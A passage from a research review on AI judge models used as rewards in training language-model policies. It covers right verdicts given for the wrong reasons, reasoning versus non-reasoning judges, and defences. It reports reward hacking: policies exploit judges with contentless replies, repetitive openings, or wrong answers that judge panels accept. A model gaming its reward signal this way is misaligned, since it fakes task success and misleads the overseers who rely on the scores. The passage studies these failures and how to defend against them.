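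Agreement also doesn't show whether the reference judge would make the same errors that the trained judge still makes. In this experiment, whether the two judges shared those errors may have determined which policies seemed to succeed.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, found a similar mismatch with different judges. They compared RRM-32B, a trained reasoning judge, with the general-purpose Qwen3-14B. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 points on three preference benchmarks. Each judge then supervised the training of a copy of the same Qwen3-8B policy. Rewards rose steadily in both cases, but the average score on tests of mathematics, code and general requests rose for the policy trained with Qwen3-14B and collapsed for the one trained with RRM-32B. Even the better policy gained only on general requests, and its mathematics scores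 fell slightly.

Lai and colleagues traced the difference to the judges' explanations. In their illustration, a user who is upset about a presentation that went badly gets one sympathetic reply and one clinical reply. A judge correctly picks the sympathetic reply but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A benchmark would count this verdict as correct, but in training it teaches the policy to write bulleted lists.

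To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write or compile a reference explanation for each pair and check whether the judge's explanation matched it:

spurious correctness = right verdicts with a mismatched explanation / all right verdicts

This share ranged from 37 to 62% for RRM-32B across the three benchmarks and from 20 to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Training a judge on verdicts alone can make the problem worse. On one benchmark, it raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Lai and colleagues therefore rewarded a judge only if its verdict was right and its explanation matched the reference. The table shows the policy's average score on eight benchmarks after it was trained against each kind of judge. Before that training, the average was 53.9.

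| Judge's training | Policy with 8B judge | Policy with 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| Rewarded for verdict and explanation | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the judges on verdicts did almost nothing here to improve the policies trained against them. The 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly worse policy after this training than before, although its benchmark accuracy had risen or stayed level.

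Across all the judges they used in training, Lai and colleagues report that a judge's benchmark accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the policy trained against it (0.22 to 0.38). The share of pairs where the judge gave both the right verdict and an explanation matching Gemini's correlated strongly (0.92 to 0.96). This contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B. For the six judges in the table above, the paper's figures give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. The stricter measure is still the better guide, but accuracy is more informative than the correlations across all judges suggest. An explanation that differs from Gemini's can also be sound, since there can be several good reasons to prefer an answer.

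### When judges without reasoning do better

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found nearly the opposite of what Liu and colleagues did. Their task was creative writing, and their reference judge was a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, using either SFT to give only a verdict or GRPO to reason before giving one. They then used these judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories and learns from the judge's choice between them.

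The reasoning judges matched the reference more often on a fixed test at every size. But policies trained against the judges without reasoning reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two-thirds of direct comparisons. The difference was within the margin of error in three of the eight matched comparisons.

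More accurate judges did not always train better policies, even when the judges came from the same training run. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several stages of its training. It matched 79.2% of the reference verdicts after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO and no distillation, which also failed for Liu and colleagues. The reference judges differed too. The one in the Reddit experiment gave its verdict without reasoning, while gpt-oss-120b reasoned at length. In each study, the judges built most like the reference did best in training. Raychev and colleagues suggest that shared preferences may explain part of their result, but they did not test this. A different, larger Qwen3 model compared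 the best stories from the two kinds of training and preferred those from the judges without reasoning in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

High ratings again concealed a defect. In one of the winning policies, 94% of the stories opened with the same line.

### Limiting the damage

A reference answer makes judging easier but does not rule out hacking. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that judges with the right answer in their prompt can still accept replies with no content. They nearly eliminated the problem by adding 20,000 such replies, labelled as wrong, to a judge's 160,000 training examples.

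Two studies from late 2026 examined what predicts judge hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that policies tended to exploit a judge less deeply if the judge was better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training began. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiplied how often the untrained policy produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it, and could usually predict from the result which flaw the policy would exploit first.

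Liu and colleagues suggest training judges on misleading outputs, updating their prompts and combining several judges. Combining judges is only a partial defence. In Zhou's experiment, a strict panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that the policy had learned to write. If a program can check some of the answers, developers can track real accuracy alongside the judge's score. For other tasks, they need people to read samples of the policy's output throughout training, especially after a sudden rise in reward.
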